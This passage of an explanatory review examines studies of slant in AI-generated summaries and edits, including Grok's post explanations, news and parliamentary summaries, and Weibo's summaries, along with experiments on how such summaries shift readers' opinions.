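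They also modelled the effect of passing many users' posts through the same language model. Each simulated user partly keeps their initial opinion and partly adopts what they read. If everyone gives their initial opinion a weight of λ and influence between users is balanced, the average opinion eventually shifts by the language model's one-off bias multiplied by (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)). With λ at 0.3 and m at 0.8, the multiplier is about 1.6. In simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, the shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. Both results assume that readers adjust their opinions in this way, so they show only how a small bias could grow.

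### One instruction behind a slant in Grok

Tsirtsis and colleagues also traced a slant to its cause, which audits can rarely do. On the social network X, users can click "Explain this post" to get background from the model Grok. The feature adds information rather than condensing a text, so its task is less narrow than summarising. X has published the instructions it gives Grok for this, and the researchers used them to recreate the feature.

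In one study, Grok explained 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed them, five times each. Each explanation contained three claims, and GPT-5.4 labelled all 1,170 claims as pro-choice, neutral or pro-life. For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the post and only 4% opposed it. Grok's claims were an estimated 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a plausible range of 9 to 38 points.

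They then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Only the instruction to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" made a significant difference to this gap. ("Based" is internet slang for saying what one thinks regardless of others' approval.) Adding it to the other three widened the gap by about 20 points, and without it there was no statistically significant bias.

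The instruction doesn't mention abortion. Grok probably treats support for abortion rights as the mainstream view, so an instruction to challenge the mainstream leads it to argue against abortion rights. X may not have intended that result. The test covered one topic and 78 old posts, and a single judge model labelled the claims, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the judge used the same standard with and without the instruction, so the comparison is more trustworthy than the percentages themselves. The test also shows why outsiders need access to a product's instructions. If X had kept them private, the slant would have looked like a property of Grok itself.

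### Edits that change an essay's conclusion

The posts in that experiment were short. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied longer arguments in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT, and had then revised after an expert commented on them. Three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) revised the same first drafts using the same comments, so the researchers could compare each student's revision directly with the models' revisions.

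The students' edits moved the essays slightly and in many different directions on a numerical map of meaning, while the models' edits moved them further and in a common direction. The models did this even when told to make minimal edits or correct only the grammar. When asked for minimal edits, they still produced essays with 31–56% fewer pronouns and 40–87% more adjectives than the drafts. The map reflects style as well as opinion, so movement on it does not prove that an argument changed.

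Some individual edits show a slant. One student concluded that "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to fix the grammar, kept the conclusion but wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reversed the student's reason, so it no longer supports the conclusion. Abdulhai and colleagues believe that the models generally pushed the essays towards supporting self-driving cars, but they base this on examples like this one rather than a count of the essays' positions.

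The models also made the essays more emotional, with 37–54% more positive words and 24–38% more negative ones in general revisions. But the browsers usually removed emotion from the news. How a model changes a news article when condensing it may therefore not predict how it changes a student's essay.

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini. Among those who relied on it heavily, the proportion of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than among people without access to a model. These heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result as everyone else.

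The study assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how much to use it, so the model did not necessarily cause the heavy users to abandon their opinions. Of the 55 people with access, 28 used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of people without access. People with no firm view about money and happiness may be more inclined both to let the model write for them and to take a neutral position. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not would avoid this problem, as would asking people for their opinion before they start to write.

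## Whose views survive when many texts are summarised

When a model condenses many people's texts into one, no original shows how much room each person should get. The author of an edited essay, by contrast, can compare the new version with the old. Suppose the council holds a hearing on the shelter, 24 people speak, and the clerk asks a model for a one-page summary. The model has to divide the page among the speakers and merge what they said. If nine of them complain about the number of beds, the summary may make the point once, in one speaker's terms, and how well it represents the other eight then depends on how well that speaker put it.

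Proportional and equal representation are rules for dividing a summary's space among views, but most requests don't specify a rule. Researchers have therefore started to measure what models do by default when they summarise news articles, parliamentary speeches and social media posts.

### Equal numbers of articles, unequal shares

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, collected 742 articles about 181 news events. Each event had at least one article from an outlet that AllSides rates as left, one from the centre and one from the right. Thirteen open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba wrote a "comprehensive summary" of each event. For one test, the researchers gave the models equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, and used a classifier to estimate how much of the summaries leaned each way. Equal shares would be about 0.33 each. These are seven of the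 results, rounded to two decimal places:

| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.51 |

Across all 13 models, the centre's share ranged from 0.041 to 0.223. The right's share was above a third in every model and exceeded the left's in ten. Only the smallest Qwen model leaned clearly left. The 3B model was almost even, and the three larger ones produced more right-leaning text than left-leaning, although Huang and colleagues describe Qwen as the most left-leaning family.

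The way the shares were measured may explain part of the shortage of centre content. The researchers based the input shares on the outlets' ratings, but the output shares on a classifier that reads only the summary and does not trace sentences back to articles. Suppose the classifier recognises centre text 30% of the time and mislabels partisan text as centre 5% of the time. A summary with equal shares of left, centre and right content would then score 0.13 for the centre, well inside the reported range. Running the classifier on text made up of equal shares of sentences from left, centre and right source articles would show how much of the shortfall it creates. Comparisons between models are more reliable, because any fault in the classifier affects them all. The classifier alone is unlikely to explain why two models from the same family scored 0.38 and 0.66 for the right.

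### How a summary can lose the centre and still read as centrist

This result does not necessarily contradict the audits of single articles, which mostly found that summaries drift towards the centre. Those audits gave each summary one label for how the whole text reads, whereas Huang and colleagues tried to measure whose content a summary includes.

A four-sentence summary of three newspapers' reports on the shelter could take two sentences about the residents from the left-leaning paper and two about crime from the right-leaning paper. A judge who reads the whole summary might well call it centrist because the two sides balance, even though it contains nothing from the centrist paper.

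Centrist outlets may also lose out because their reports overlap with the others. The vote, the date and the cost probably appear in all three reports, while the partisan papers add arguments and quotations. A summary meant to be comprehensive will state the shared facts once and use the remaining space for whatever is distinctive. The centrist paper then drops out, even if the model has no bias against moderate views.

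This explains how both findings could be true, but it doesn't establish that they are. The classifier in the multi-article study is also affected by wording, so it only indirectly measures whose content survives. A measure such as Equal Coverage, which compares each source text with the summary, would be a better test.

### Larger models and fairer instructions

Huang and colleagues scored the models on five measures:

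- the share of sentences with a neutral tone
- the gap between the most and least represented leanings
- the distance between the summary's mix of leanings and the input's
- the share of the people, places and organisations in the articles that the summary names
- how closely the summary's attitude towards the most prominent of these matches the articles'

The paper concludes that medium-sized models, including Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, did best overall, but this depends on how one weighs the five measures. Qwen's 72B model wrote more neutral sentences than its 7B model (53% compared with 41%) and had a smaller gap between leanings, but its mix of views was further from the input's.

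The two models with the smallest gaps, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 72B, were also the two furthest from the input's mix. This is odd because 75 of the 181 events had just one article from each leaning, so equal and proportional representation are the same for those events. The likely reason is that the researchers calculated the gap from labels on single sentences, but the distance from the classifier's confidence about the whole summary. A buyer who chose a medium-sized model for its fairness would be relying on measures that disagree.

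The researchers also tried to make the medium-sized models fairer by changing the instructions. In separate versions, they told the model to avoid political bias, told it that it was an unbiased summariser, listed steps for representing several viewpoints, or revealed each publisher's leaning. The list of steps improved fairness most consistently, but no version worked for every model. Revealing the leanings made the summaries more neutral in tone but harmed their quality the most.

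In all three families, none of the instructions much improved the models' attitudes towards the people in the news, and models told to be fair named fewer of the people and organisations in the articles. An instruction meant to prevent favouritism can therefore leave more people out of a summary.

Choosing among finished summaries worked no better. The largest model in each family compared its family's summaries and picked the one it judged fairest. This narrowed the gap between leanings for Llama, made hardly any difference for Qwen, and improved one measure for Gemma but worsened others.

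### Measuring whether a speaker is in the summary

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, measured coverage of individuals, which is closer to what the speakers at the shelter hearing would want to know. They used 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates held in 2005 and 2006. They chose debates this old because they needed both the original transcripts and official translations, which the Parliament later stopped publishing. Five models wrote the summaries: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, Microsoft's Phi-4 and the small 4B version of Gemma 3.

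To compute the measure, another model, Qwen3, first extracts whatever the finished summary attributes to a given speaker. BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity in meaning, then compares this extract with the original speech. If the summary never mentions the speaker, the extract is empty and the score is 0.

The score has two components. Recall is how much of the speech the extract covers, and it is low when the summary leaves things out. Precision is how much of the extract the speech supports, so a low value means the summary includes claims the speaker didn't make.

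Cunningham and colleagues show why the extraction step matters with a toy debate about an office budget. One person wants to spend more on doughnuts, one thinks that would be a waste, and one prefers pastries. When they compared whole summaries with the whole debate, a summary that swapped the first two people's opinions scored 0.72 and an accurate paraphrase scored 0.62. When they compared speaker by speaker, the swapped summary scored 0.50 and the paraphrase 0.56.

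Three experts checked the extracts for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate and complete. The choice of extraction model made little difference, as the scores from any two of four models had a correlation of at least 0.74.

### Speakers lost in the middle

When a model summarised a whole debate in one step, how well it covered a speaker depended heavily on their place in the order. The Claude models covered early speakers best, while Phi-4 and Gemma gave the most coverage to the last ones and left out many in the middle.

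Cunningham and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler one, telling the model to "give equal attention to all speakers", had no significant effect on the order bias in any model. In GPT-5 it seems to have made the bias worse, since the published coefficients imply that the score for a speaker in the middle fell from 0.42 to 0.28.

The other remedy was hierarchical summarising, in which the model first summarises each speech separately, using a fixed template for the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments, the proposals and a few quotations. In the fullest version, it then summarises all the positions together, all the arguments together and so on, and finally combines these summaries into one text. The table gives the scores that the study's regression coefficients imply for the first speaker, one in the middle and the last.

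| Model | One step (first / middle / last) | Fullest hierarchical version (first / middle / last) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 / 0.17 / 0.22 | 0.38 / 0.26 / 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 / 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.26 / 0.21 / 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.44 / 0.47 / 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 / 0.08 / 0.19 | 0.15 / 0.15 / 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.10 / 0.09 / 0.09 |

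The hierarchical method made coverage more even in every model, though GPT-5's was already fairly even. It probably helps because each speech is summarised separately, so the model cannot skip one while reading a long transcript. But some of the added evenness came from covering the first speakers less. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the first speaker's score fell by 0.09, while the middle speaker's rose by only 0.03.

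Huang and colleagues found no significant effect of order in any of their 195 statistical tests, which compared putting a left, centre or right article first with a random order. But their models read only about four articles, with a limit of 5,000 words, while the debates averaged 25 speeches. They also measured each summary's overall leaning and other totals, which could stay the same even if the model skipped whichever article was in the middle. The two results are therefore compatible, and order probably matters more when there are more texts.

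*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summarising public consultations, using 3,000 written opinions it had collected, 300 on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. It reports that the models systematically under-represented minority views and showed an order bias. To score the summaries, the researchers trained a small judge model on ratings from people who had first written down their own opinion on the question. The judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model in the comparison. A correlation of 0.48 is still modest, so the judge is better suited to finding patterns across many summaries than to deciding whether one summary is fair.

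### Language and party

Hierarchical summarising did not solve the other two problems that Cunningham and colleagues found.

The language of a speech also affected how faithfully the models covered it, though less than speaking order did. The Claude models covered speeches in English more faithfully than those in other languages, and across the models generally, coverage tended to be worse for speakers of languages with little text online. The researchers used the number of Wikipedia articles in a language as a rough guide to how much of it the models had been trained on. The effect also appeared when the models worked from the official English translations, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that the translations had lost information, because the Parliament often translated through a third language.

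The measure may also be flawed. It compares an English extract with the speech in its original language. The model it uses is probably weaker in less common languages, so a speech in Estonian might get a low score even if the summary covered it perfectly. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and it would explain why official translations did not help.

Coverage also depended on party. Even after adjusting for speaking order, the Claude models covered speakers from left-of-centre groups more fully than others. The difference was in recall, meaning that the summaries left out more of what the other speakers had said, rather than misquoting them. Phi-4 had a similar bias, but it was visible only with hierarchical summarising. When Phi-4 summarised in one step, it left out so many speakers that their party made little difference.

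The evidence doesn't show that political preference causes this pattern, although it looks that way. The reported regression for party adjusts only for speaking order. If left-of-centre groups had more English speakers, gave longer speeches or made more specific proposals, a model with no political leaning might still cover them better. The template might also help speakers who made proposals, because it has a slot for proposals. The result is weak evidence about models in general, since Huang and colleagues found more right-leaning than left-leaning text from most of the models they tested.

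### Weibo's cheerful summaries

A summariser given hundreds of texts may use only some of them. The Chinese social network Weibo generates summaries of the posts under a trending hashtag, but bases them on a small selection. In *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content*, Liu and Zhang (2026) used this to separate any bias in the choice of posts from any bias in the writing of the summary.

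The researchers collected the summaries for 2,421 hashtags from November 2024, the 22,172 posts that Weibo listed as references, and 644,485 posts under the same hashtags. On average, each hashtag had about 266 posts, of which Weibo listed about nine as references. A classifier rated the sentiment of each text on a scale from roughly −2 (negative) to 2 (positive).

| Text | Average sentiment |
|---|---|
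| All posts | 0.39 |
| Posts selected as references | 0.45 |
| Summaries | 1.04 |

Selecting the posts and writing the summary both made the picture more positive, but the writing accounts for about nine tenths of the change. The evidence for bias in the selection is also weaker than Liu and Zhang suggest. They found a significant difference between the reference posts and all posts for 1,939 hashtags. But their test treats the midpoint of about nine posts as an exact figure, and nine posts picked at random would often differ noticeably from the other 257. The count also includes differences in either direction, so the average shift is a better measure of bias, and it is small, at 0.06.

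The shift in the writing is about ten times as large, but the classifier may have partly detected the upbeat style of machine-written prose, as it may have with the polished Twitter posts.

Liu and Zhang noticed that Weibo tended to select posts from verified institutions and accounts with many followers, though they didn't measure this. They also pointed out that the Chinese government has long promoted "positive energy" online. An outsider can't tell whether Weibo's developers wanted cheerful summaries, trained the model on cheerful text, or assumed that large accounts are more reliable.

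To see whether the summaries affected public sentiment, the researchers compared how posts changed over time under hashtags with and without a summary. Relative to posts under hashtags without a summary, posts became 0.04 points less positive where the summary was positive and 0.01 points more positive where it was negative. Neither change was statistically significant, and the margins of error are narrow enough to rule out a large effect on what people posted. But readers had to scroll down to a folded summary and click on it, and probably few did, so the result is only weak evidence of how reading a summary affects people.

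### Mechanical causes with political effects

These cases have two kinds of cause, which need different remedies. A mechanical cause depends on features of a text other than what it argues, such as its position, length, language or overlap with other texts. A political preference would make the model treat a text differently because of the side the text takes.

Researchers can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If they shuffle the speeches and a speaker's coverage changes, position is responsible. If they change only the party named beside a speech and the coverage changes, the model is responding to the party. They could also test whether the model responds to the argument by rewriting a speech to argue the opposite case at the same length and in the same language. Cunningham and colleagues compared real speeches, which differ in many ways at once, so any of those ways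 could explain a difference between parties.

A mechanical cause, such as speaking order, can still have a political effect, because the two sides of a dispute rarely match in such features. Suppose that eight supporters of closing the shelter speak first at the hearing because a business association signed them up early, followed by eight opponents and then eight people with mixed views. If Claude Sonnet 4 summarised the hearing in one step and behaved as it did with the European debates, the supporters would average about 0.32 and the opponents about 0.18. The opponents would have reason to call the summary biased, even though the supporters would have averaged just as low if they had spoken second.

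Over many hearings, such effects cancel out if the speaking order is random, but not if it depends on the speakers' power. Parliaments, for example, often let the spokespeople of the largest parties open a debate. Differences in how well a model handles each language don't cancel out either when language is linked to speakers' interests. In the European Parliament, language is linked to nationality, so a model that covers Lithuanian speeches poorly also covers Lithuania's interests poorly. At the hearing, the shelter's own residents might be the ones who need an interpreter. The apparent advantage of large accounts on Weibo could also have a mechanical cause, but it would still affect which views survive, because institutions with many followers say different things from the people who complain about them.

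The tendency to neglect minority views is harder to classify. A model may drop an argument just because few people made it, whatever its content. But the number of people on each side is part of the dispute, and whether the omission wrongs the minority depends on which standard of representation applies.

It is unclear whether people would do better. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) notes that civil servants who analyse consultation responses plausibly lose information and introduce bias too, because nobody can reliably take in that much text. An official who has read 200 letters may well remember the first and last ones best. Neither the news study nor the studies of the Parliament and Weibo compared the models with people summarising the same material, so they show that the models' coverage is uneven but not that it is worse than people's.

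Mechanical causes are usually easier to fix, because a developer can shuffle the texts, summarise each one separately or pay for better translations without deciding which side deserves more room. It makes sense to fix them first and then measure the parties' coverage again, because a model that leaves out most of the speakers can appear to treat the parties alike, as Phi-4's results show.

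## Whether slanted summaries change what readers think

Most of the worry about slanted summaries concerns their effect on readers, though a speaker who is left out has grounds to complain even if nobody's opinion changes. A council member who reads only summary A of the shelter report may support the closure more than one who reads only summary B. A few experiments have tested whether summaries have this kind of effect.

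### A tenth of a point

The best evidence on unrequested slant comes from *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026). Shu, Karell and colleagues recruited 1,912 Americans to read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work, and a 1968 campaign by the Third World Liberation Front, a coalition of student groups, for courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour.

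Each participant read about both events in one of four versions. One came from Wikipedia and the other three from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they gave it liberal or conservative opinions taken from survey data. All three GPT-4o versions were factually accurate but differed in framing. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

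| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences are statistically significant. Cohen's d is the difference divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely opinions vary. With a d of 0.14, a randomly chosen reader of the default version would be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The difference of 0.10 would also result if one reader in ten moved a full point and the rest didn't move.

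This effect is small, but deliberately slanting the text also had small effects. The default version moved opinions about half as far as the deliberately liberal version, and about as far as the deliberately conservative version moved them in the opposite direction.

It is less clear whose opinions moved. The liberal version shifted liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts (0.18 to 0.21 points), while the conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives. The default version had no significant effect within any of the three groups, and Shu and colleagues report moderate statistical support for no effect. That is hard to reconcile with an effect in the whole sample, which should be roughly the average of the three groups' effects. More likely, the groups were too small to detect it. If the groups were equal in size, each comparison would involve about 160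 readers per version and would detect an effect of this size only about a quarter of the time.

### Wikipedia as the zero point

The experiment compares GPT-4o's summaries with Wikipedia entries, so the difference could come from a liberal lean in the summaries, a conservative lean in these entries, or both. It had no group that read nothing, so it doesn't show what people would have thought without a summary.

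Wikipedia and the default version are on opposite sides of the midpoint between the two deliberately slanted versions (about 3.52), and almost equally far from it. But that midpoint isn't a reliable centre either, because GPT-4o may write one side's version more forcefully than the other's. The same problem affected Vijay and colleagues' comparison of neutral and partisan summaries.

In supplementary tests, GPT-4o tended to produce liberal framing by default for a wide range of similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black riots, even when the researchers dropped the instruction to act as a historian. These tests examined the texts but not their effect on readers. GPT-4o's prose might also have been more vivid or easier to follow than Wikipedia's, which could change its influence for reasons unrelated to politics.

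Wikipedia is still a sensible baseline for practical purposes, because many people would otherwise have read it. The result suggests that switching from Wikipedia to GPT-4o for these two events makes readers' opinions slightly more liberal. It doesn't show which source is closer to neutral.

According to PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, the researchers used obscure events to isolate the persuasive power of the text. People who know little about a strike in 1919 have few facts to weigh against the summary, so a summary about more familiar topics such as abortion or immigration might move them less. The task was also looser than condensing a supplied article, because the model seems to have drawn on its own knowledge of the events.

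### One-sided summaries on a search page

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested how much entirely one-sided summaries change people's attitudes. They showed 2,004 people mock search results about debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, and the others had one stressing either benefits or harms, at the top or in the middle of the page.

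Readers of the benefit version had more favourable attitudes to the issue than people who saw no summary (d = 0.25), and readers of the harm version had less favourable ones (d = 0.27). The harm version also reduced intention to act and support for related policies, though these effects were slightly smaller. The benefit version had no significant effect on either.

A summary written to be entirely one-sided moved attitudes about twice as far as GPT-4o's default history did. The comparison is rough because the topics, scales and baselines differ, and because Xu and colleagues' participants could also read the ordinary search results on the same page. But it suggests that an unintended slant in a single summary is likely to have a small effect, since even a deliberate slant has a modest one.

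Attitudes also shifted more when the summary was at the top of the page than when it was in the middle, although when the two versions were analysed separately, the difference was significant only for the harm version. The benefit version had more influence on the attitudes of people who knew less about the issue, which fits the concern about obscure events, but the harm version showed no such pattern.

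### Seventy shoppers

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) report a much larger effect in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, where people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. This is the only experiment discussed here that compares a summary with its source text.

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that 70 people said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary, compared with 52% after reading the original. The products were items such as headsets and radios, and nobody had to spend any money.

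The result depends on which summaries the participants saw. Alessa and colleagues told the paper's peer reviewers that they used only cases in which the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, such cases made up about 4% of review summaries from each of the four models tested. If 4% of summaries raise the chance of a purchase by 32 points, the average increase over all summaries is only about 1.3 points. Even this estimate leaves out the summaries that made a positive review sound neutral, which were more common than the ones shown to the shoppers.

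The test was small but probably shows a real effect. The reported statistics imply roughly 700 decisions, or about ten per person, and the main significance test appears to treat them as independent, which exaggerates the strength of the evidence. But a gap this wide would be unlikely to arise by chance even if each person had made only one decision and half of them had read summaries. The result supports the narrow and unsurprising claim that people who read a wrongly favourable account of a review are more willing to buy. A summary that turns a complaint into praise is unfaithful, so the result provides little evidence about summaries that are faithful but slanted.

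The paper's figures on the summaries themselves rest on far more data, with 2,000 source texts divided between product reviews and news interviews. In the published version, models changed the sentiment of the source in 26.42% of cases and gave too much weight to its opening in 10.12%, up from 21.86% and 5.94% in the earlier version. The increase comes entirely from two models, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 27B, which the researchers added after a reviewer asked about them and which scored worse than most of the others.

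Both percentages should be read with some care. For sentiment, GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. In a separate check on 500 reviews, its ratings matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of texts at random, about 15% of source-summary pairs would seem to change sentiment even if none did, which is close to the rate for three of the original four models on product reviews. GPT-4o-mini's real error rate may be lower, since a customer's stars don't always match what they wrote.

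To measure bias towards early text, the researchers split each source into thirds and counted a summary as biased if its similarity to the first third exceeded its similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05. They accept that this threshold is a simple rule of thumb. They also assumed that every part of an interview deserves equal weight, but the reviewer overseeing the paper objected that, if so, "there would be no point in summarization". Another reviewer pointed out that the paper doesn't compare the models with human summarisers, so the percentages cannot show whether people would do better.

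### Better comments, but less engagement

Summaries can also do some good. In two preregistered experiments on simulated social media, reported in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026), adding AI summaries improved the quality of users' comments and did not systematically make the comments more toxic or negative. People presumably write more relevant replies when they know what a discussion is about.

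The summaries also reduced engagement with the discussions. If the people who dropped out would have written careless comments, average quality could rise without anyone writing better. Whether that would count as an improvement depends on how much one values participation.

Comments also became closer in meaning to the summaries. Heseltine and colleagues think the summaries act as anchors that shape how users put their political arguments, though the change could be harmless, because people who have read a summary are more likely to stick to the subject. If the summaries do act as anchors, a summary of a discussion about the shelter that mentioned only crime and cost might lead readers to argue about those topics, even if they oppose the closure. Asking readers only whether they support the closure would not reveal that effect.

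### Readers who regard chatbots as neutral

Readers can allow for a slant they expect, but are less likely to do so when a source seems neutral. The Center for News, Technology and Innovation, a research organisation, reported in January 2026 that many of its respondents worried about political bias in traditional news but regarded chatbots as "neutral". The source for this finding is Voitl and Roth's essay *Frame-Checking Generative AI's Role in Transmitting News* (2026), which is critical of AI summaries. They add that the chatbots' frequent factual errors did not reduce people's trust.

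Voitl and Roth call the study's data "relatively small" and don't give the number of respondents. They also say the pattern occurs among habitual AI users, who probably think better of chatbots than other people do. The report is therefore evidence that some users hold this view, but not of how common it is.

Xu and colleagues' search experiment offers some evidence that readers' view of AI matters. The more people trusted AI in general, the more the benefit version moved their attitudes. The harm version's effect on attitudes did not vary with trust, but its effect on intentions and policy support was larger among people who trusted AI more. The researchers measured trust but did not vary it, so trusting people may simply be easier to persuade. A more direct test would attribute the same summary to a chatbot for some readers and to a named newspaper for others.

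### Whether modest effects accumulate

A shift of a tenth of a point would matter more if it happened repeatedly. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, a press release about the history experiment, calls the effects "modest" but says they "could compound" in people who often ask chatbots for facts.

Whether slanted summaries change what readers think depends mainly on how long each summary's effect lasts. Suppose that every summary on a subject shifts a reader's opinion by 0.1 points, and that a fraction r of any earlier shift survives until the next summary. After many summaries, the total shift approaches 0.1 / (1 − r). That is only 0.2 points if half of each shift survives, but a full point if nine tenths survives, enough to take someone from moderate to somewhat liberal. The experiments measured opinions in a single session, so r can't be estimated from them.

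The formula also assumes that each summary has the same effect as the first, in the same direction. A second summary that repeats a familiar point probably has less effect, and slants on one subject may differ between products, as the browser audit found. Shifts on separate subjects don't necessarily add up either. Someone who reads about a hundred events may become slightly more favourable to a hundred causes without becoming much more liberal overall.

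Effects can also add up across people. Voitl and Roth cite a Pew Research Center report from June 2026 in which roughly 60% of Americans said they read AI summaries in search engines. Suppose that opinion on some question follows a bell curve, with half the public on each side. A shift of 0.14 standard deviations among 60% of people would change the split to about 53:47, which could decide a close referendum. This would happen only if those people read summaries on that question with the same slant and the effect lasted until they voted. The effect also depends on what they would have read instead, since a partisan article might have moved them further than a softened summary of it.

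There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Weibo's cheerful summaries had no significant effect on the sentiment of later posts, but few users probably opened them. The large cumulative shifts in Tsirtsis and colleagues' study of rewritten posts came from simulations. No one appears to have followed the same readers through months of ordinary use. Such a study could randomly assign people to browser assistants that summarise news in different ways, then measure their opinions again some weeks after the assistants were switched off.
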